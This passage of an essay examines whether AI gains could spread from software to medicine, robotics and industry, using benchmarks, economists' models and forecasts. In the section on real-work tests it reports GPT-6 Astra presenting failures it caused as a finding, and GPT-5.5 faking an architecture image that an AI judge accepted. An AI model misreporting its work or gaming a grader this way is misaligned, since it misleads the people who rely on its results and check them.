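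Spending patterns give more direct evidence of a ceiling. When something gets cheaper, its share of spending falls if other things are poor substitutes for it (an elasticity below 1) and rises if they are good ones. Nordhaus tested this on 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little share, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1% a year. If AI makes legal advice or software far cheaper and people spend a growing share of their income on them, the ceiling is high or doesn't exist. If that share goes to housing and nursing instead, bottlenecks in such sectors are limiting growth.

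An explosion in productivity would show up quickly in national figures, but a modest gain would show up only slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that annual growth varies randomly around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point rise in the trend, economists would need about two years of data. For a one-point rise, they would need about 18 years.

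## How gains might spread from software to other fields

Even unlimited free software would make the economy only a few percent richer, so a singularity in economic growth depends on AI becoming as good at other work as it is at coding. AI has improved in nearly every field where researchers have measured it, but from very different starting points and at different speeds.

### Task length across fields

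METR measures how long a task AI can finish, mostly using software tasks, so its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the measure to existing tests in other fields. The method assumes that the odds of failure rise by a fixed factor each time task length doubles. On METR's own tasks that factor is about 1.8, so a model that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete about 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour ones. Where a test published only an overall score, METR worked backwards from that score to estimate how long a task the model could finish.

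By early 2025, the best models could handle coding problems, maths contests and science questions that take people 50 to 200 minutes, and that length was doubling every two to six months. The tasks they could do by operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter, but their length was growing about as fast, so computer use was only about two years behind coding. METR measured Tesla's driving software by the time between failures, which doubled about every 20 months.

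Over time, slow growth can set a field back more than a late start. If one field's limit is a fiftieth of another's and both double every four months, the first field stays just under two years behind. But over five years, a limit that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold. Computer use happens in software and driving does not, so physical work may face the slower growth. The evidence for this is thin, though, because it comes from one company's cars.

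Computer use has since improved a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of a test METR used, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Most other fields have no similar update. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still refers readers to the 2025 comparison, and predicts that the limits will differ by several factors of ten across all economically valuable work.

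Even the 2025 comparison covered mostly fields that suit AI. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and people may design benchmarks mainly for skills that are about to improve. METR notes that these benchmarks hardly test the skills needed in management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### Tests on real work

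The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, 3D design, animation and audio. AI agents attempt projects that clients once paid freelancers to do, and human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. Some of that gain came from giving the newer models more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise their drafts.

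On these projects, how long a task takes a person does not predict whether a model can do it. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly. METR's trend is based on task length, which is a useful measure for coding but may not be for remote work in general.

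*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff, where 100% would mean a task was ready to automate. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

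The successors to both models lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that they also fell short in November. However, Epoch had already dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. An employer gains much less from a model that does two-thirds of a job well than from one that does all of it well, because somebody still has to find and fix the rest. A small improvement can therefore make a task worth handing over.

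Scores on harder specialist work are low but rising. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, hardware and materials science. The top score was 12% when the test came out on 1 November and 19.3% by the 26th, after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The designers wanted a test that current models would mostly fail, so these scores are a poor measure of how far the models are from a human expert. Safety filters also lower some models' results, especially in biology.

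### One model for every field

The simplest explanation of how gains spread is that AI companies train one general model, so whatever makes it better at mathematics also makes it better at medicine. The progress of general models on Microsoft's simulated patients is some evidence for this. But gains spread unevenly, even between neighbouring fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

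Patel holds a stronger version of this account. He thinks AI that automates AI research will soon produce AI that is expert in every field. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could happen as early as 2027.

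Patel bases the first half of this forecast on his argument that AI research needs little new theory. He says it rewards persistence and connecting ideas from different fields, as does the mathematics that AI already does well. His example is the Transformer. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, made training easier to run in parallel.

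There is less evidence for the second half, from AI research to every other field. An automated researcher could produce a better learning method without producing any facts about how a particular drug behaves in patients. Models using the new method would have to learn each field from much less experience than today's models need, and there is little sign of that yet. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. As of July, Epoch had seen little evidence that the models learned from their mistakes.

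If automated researchers solved that problem, Patel's forecast would become much more plausible. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. But they think it's possible that AI will become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics and computer security, long before it becomes superhuman in general.

### Practice in each field

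In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed argues that an isolated data centre could not produce experts in everything, however good its AI researchers were. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks AI improving itself in isolation would score higher on its company's own tests but only appear to approach superintelligence.

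Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Programming is unusual because the text people have left on the internet is the work itself. For most jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice, and he compares learning from these to learning chess from the commentary instead of the games. More efficient learning methods would not help much, because for many tasks the relevant data does not exist.

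Companies could try to simulate the missing practice, but then the AI has to judge its own success at work it doesn't yet understand. Reed notes that even in coding, the maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Simulations also can't reveal information that doesn't exist until people act, such as what customers will pay for a new product when they don't know themselves.

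The Remote Labor Index illustrates the grading problem. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its average matched that of human evaluators on older models. When the judge then graded GPT-5.5, it accepted 17.9% of the projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and anyone who opened its 3D model could see that the picture did not match. Training a model against such a judge would reward this sort of trick. But the judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so even a flawed grader gives some useful feedback.

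Reed's weakest premise is that AI is isolated from the world. More than a billion people already use AI, and companies can learn from how they use it. The robotics company Figure pays people to film their housework. Reed accepts that superintelligence is possible and expects it to come through this kind of contact with the world, perhaps with AI companies taking over one industry after another. Reed and Patel therefore disagree mostly about speed, and only recently. In May, Reed cited Patel as also arguing that an intelligence explosion would need broad deployment.

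Another objection is that AI might learn how to learn inside the data centre, then master new fields within days of being deployed. Reed replies that researchers could not tell which learning method was best without testing the methods on varied real problems. This reply is less convincing, because researchers can use unfamiliar games and old scientific data to test how fast a system learns, though not how well it would run a hospital.

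### Chips, robots and factories

AI could also transform other fields by expanding physical production capacity. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes the software feedback loop from two slower ones. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

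Davidson and his co-authors estimate how far each could go before reaching physical limits. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ calculations, and they assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If every calculation is equally useful, the brain is about 100,000 times as efficient. Data and algorithms better than the brain's might improve efficiency by a further factor of 10⁴ to 10¹². The middle of the combined range is a 10¹³-fold improvement in software. This suggests that software will not reach a physical limit soon, though the range is too wide to be much of a forecast.

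Chips have less room to improve. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which implies that ordinary computing could become about a million times more energy-efficient. The number of chips could grow about 100,000-fold on solar energy captured on Earth, and a further billionfold if people captured all of the sun's output. Altogether, software and hardware could multiply effective compute on Earth by 10²⁴, or about 80 doublings.

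*The industrial explosion*, an essay on how quickly the physical economy could follow, divides the process into three stages. In the first, people do physical work under AI's direction. The essay roughly estimates that workers would become twice as productive, better-run organisations would triple output, and twice as many people would do manual work. Together, these gains would multiply physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories, doubling their number about once a year with current physical technology. The third stage relies on machines that build things at a very small scale.

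Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to reach a similar estimate, that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If $1 billion of machines and buildings could produce another $1 billion of them in a year without human labour, the stock would double in that year. This growth would not require new ideas, whereas the software loop depends on continued improvements, which get steadily harder to find.

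The table compares the hypothetical rate with current rates. The figure for the world economy comes from *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the figures for technology come from *The industrial explosion*, and the average growth in robot production comes from Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*.

| What doubles | Time to double |
|---|---|
| World economy | 15 years |
| Robot production | About 3 years |
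| Efficiency of robot technology | Perhaps 1 to 4 years |
| Computing power per dollar of AI chips | About 2 years |
| Efficiency of AI algorithms | 1 year or less |
| Output of a fully automated economy (hypothetical) | About 1 year |

A stock of 100,000 robots would grow to a billion in 13 years if it doubled every year, or in 40 if it doubled every three years. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for eventual doublings every week, and the limits that natural resources would impose, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

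Current supply chains could not support an explosion in robot production. Humanoid robots need high-precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, accurate movement at a joint. Epoch AI calculates that the supply of these gears limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, though it expects the limit to rise. If humanoid shipments reached 50,000 in 2026 and then tripled every year, they would reach today's limit early in 2029. New gear factories take time to build, and people will have to build the first ones.

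More importantly, robots must be able to do the work before they can double their own numbers. A robot that completes 56% of household trials cannot run a mine or a gear factory. That missing skill has to come from general ability or practice, since industrial growth would only multiply robots that are already capable. The first stage doesn't need capable robots, but it needs people to follow AI's advice. In the Nairobi trial, clinical officers fully followed only about a fifth of the most urgent alerts that reviewers examined. Factory managers could enforce instructions more strictly, but a tenfold gain from better direction would still far exceed anything measured so far.

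### What to expect in medicine and robotics

These accounts lead to different expectations for the years up to 2030.

| If gains spread mainly through | Medicine | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | New general models choose better drug targets and treatments without new medical data | Robots with better general models manage unfamiliar chores after little practice |
| Practice in each field | Systems that learn from patients' results beat smarter models that don't | Robots improve chore by chore, as they gain experience in homes |
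| Industrial growth | Laboratories run many more experiments, but trials still take years | Robots become cheaper and far more numerous, and start to build each other |

A hospital network could test the effects of general ability and practice separately in a fairly direct way. It could compare the newest general model with an older one that had learned from the results of thousands of the network's patients. If the newer model did much better, field-specific feedback would matter less than Reed thinks. A robotics company could run a similar test by replacing the general model behind a robot with a much better one, adding no new recordings of physical tasks, and counting how many more chores the robot finished.

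Figure's results so far suggest that data from the field matters more than general ability, because Helix 2.5's large improvement came from video of people rather than from a chatbot's knowledge. They only partly support Reed, since the robots learned mostly by watching people rather than from their own mistakes in customers' homes. Results on diagnosing simulated patients suggest that general ability matters more, but they cover only the part of medicine that doctors have already written down.

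Timing would be another test. If AI takes over all of AI research and Patel is right, medicine and robotics should both speed up sharply soon afterwards. If practice is the main constraint, each field should advance only as fast as its companies can gather results.

### Forecasts

Published forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive differ by decades, partly because they refer to different achievements. The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Anthropic surveyed its staff and American adults in August for *The AI expectations gap* (2026).

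| Who | What they were asked or predicted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Expert panel | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 (median) |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2047 (median) |
| Anthropic staff | AI is capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% say yes |
| American adults | The same | 39% say yes |

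A Nobel-level discovery requires success in only one field, while the panel's milestone requires AI to master hundreds of occupations, including the hardest. Someone who thinks AI needs separate practice in each field could therefore expect the discovery by 2030 and the full set of jobs around 2050 without contradiction. The panel also answered on the assumption that the milestone comes this century. Without that assumption, anyone who doubts it would give a later date or none.

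Patel really disagrees with the panel, because he predicts that AI will meet a higher standard in more fields about twenty years sooner. They disagree about what AI will be able to do, since neither milestone requires anyone to adopt it. Some of the gap may come from timing, because the panel answered before most of the year's famous proofs, and Patel changed his mind only in the three months before November.

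Anthropic's staff and the public also disagree about what AI will be able to do. They largely agreed on what it could already do, so most of the disagreement is about how much further it will progress. Staff have seen unreleased models and know more about the research, but they also chose to work at a company built on the expectation of rapid progress, and many own part of it.

Other disputes are about how quickly AI will spread. The supply of gears limits how many robots companies can make, not how clever the robots are. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if running experiments, obtaining specialised materials and meeting regulations still took as long as before. Someone could therefore accept Patel's date for expert AI and still expect hospitals and factories to change slowly. Reed, however, argues that slow adoption would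 itself limit what AI can do, because companies would gather less of the experience their models need.
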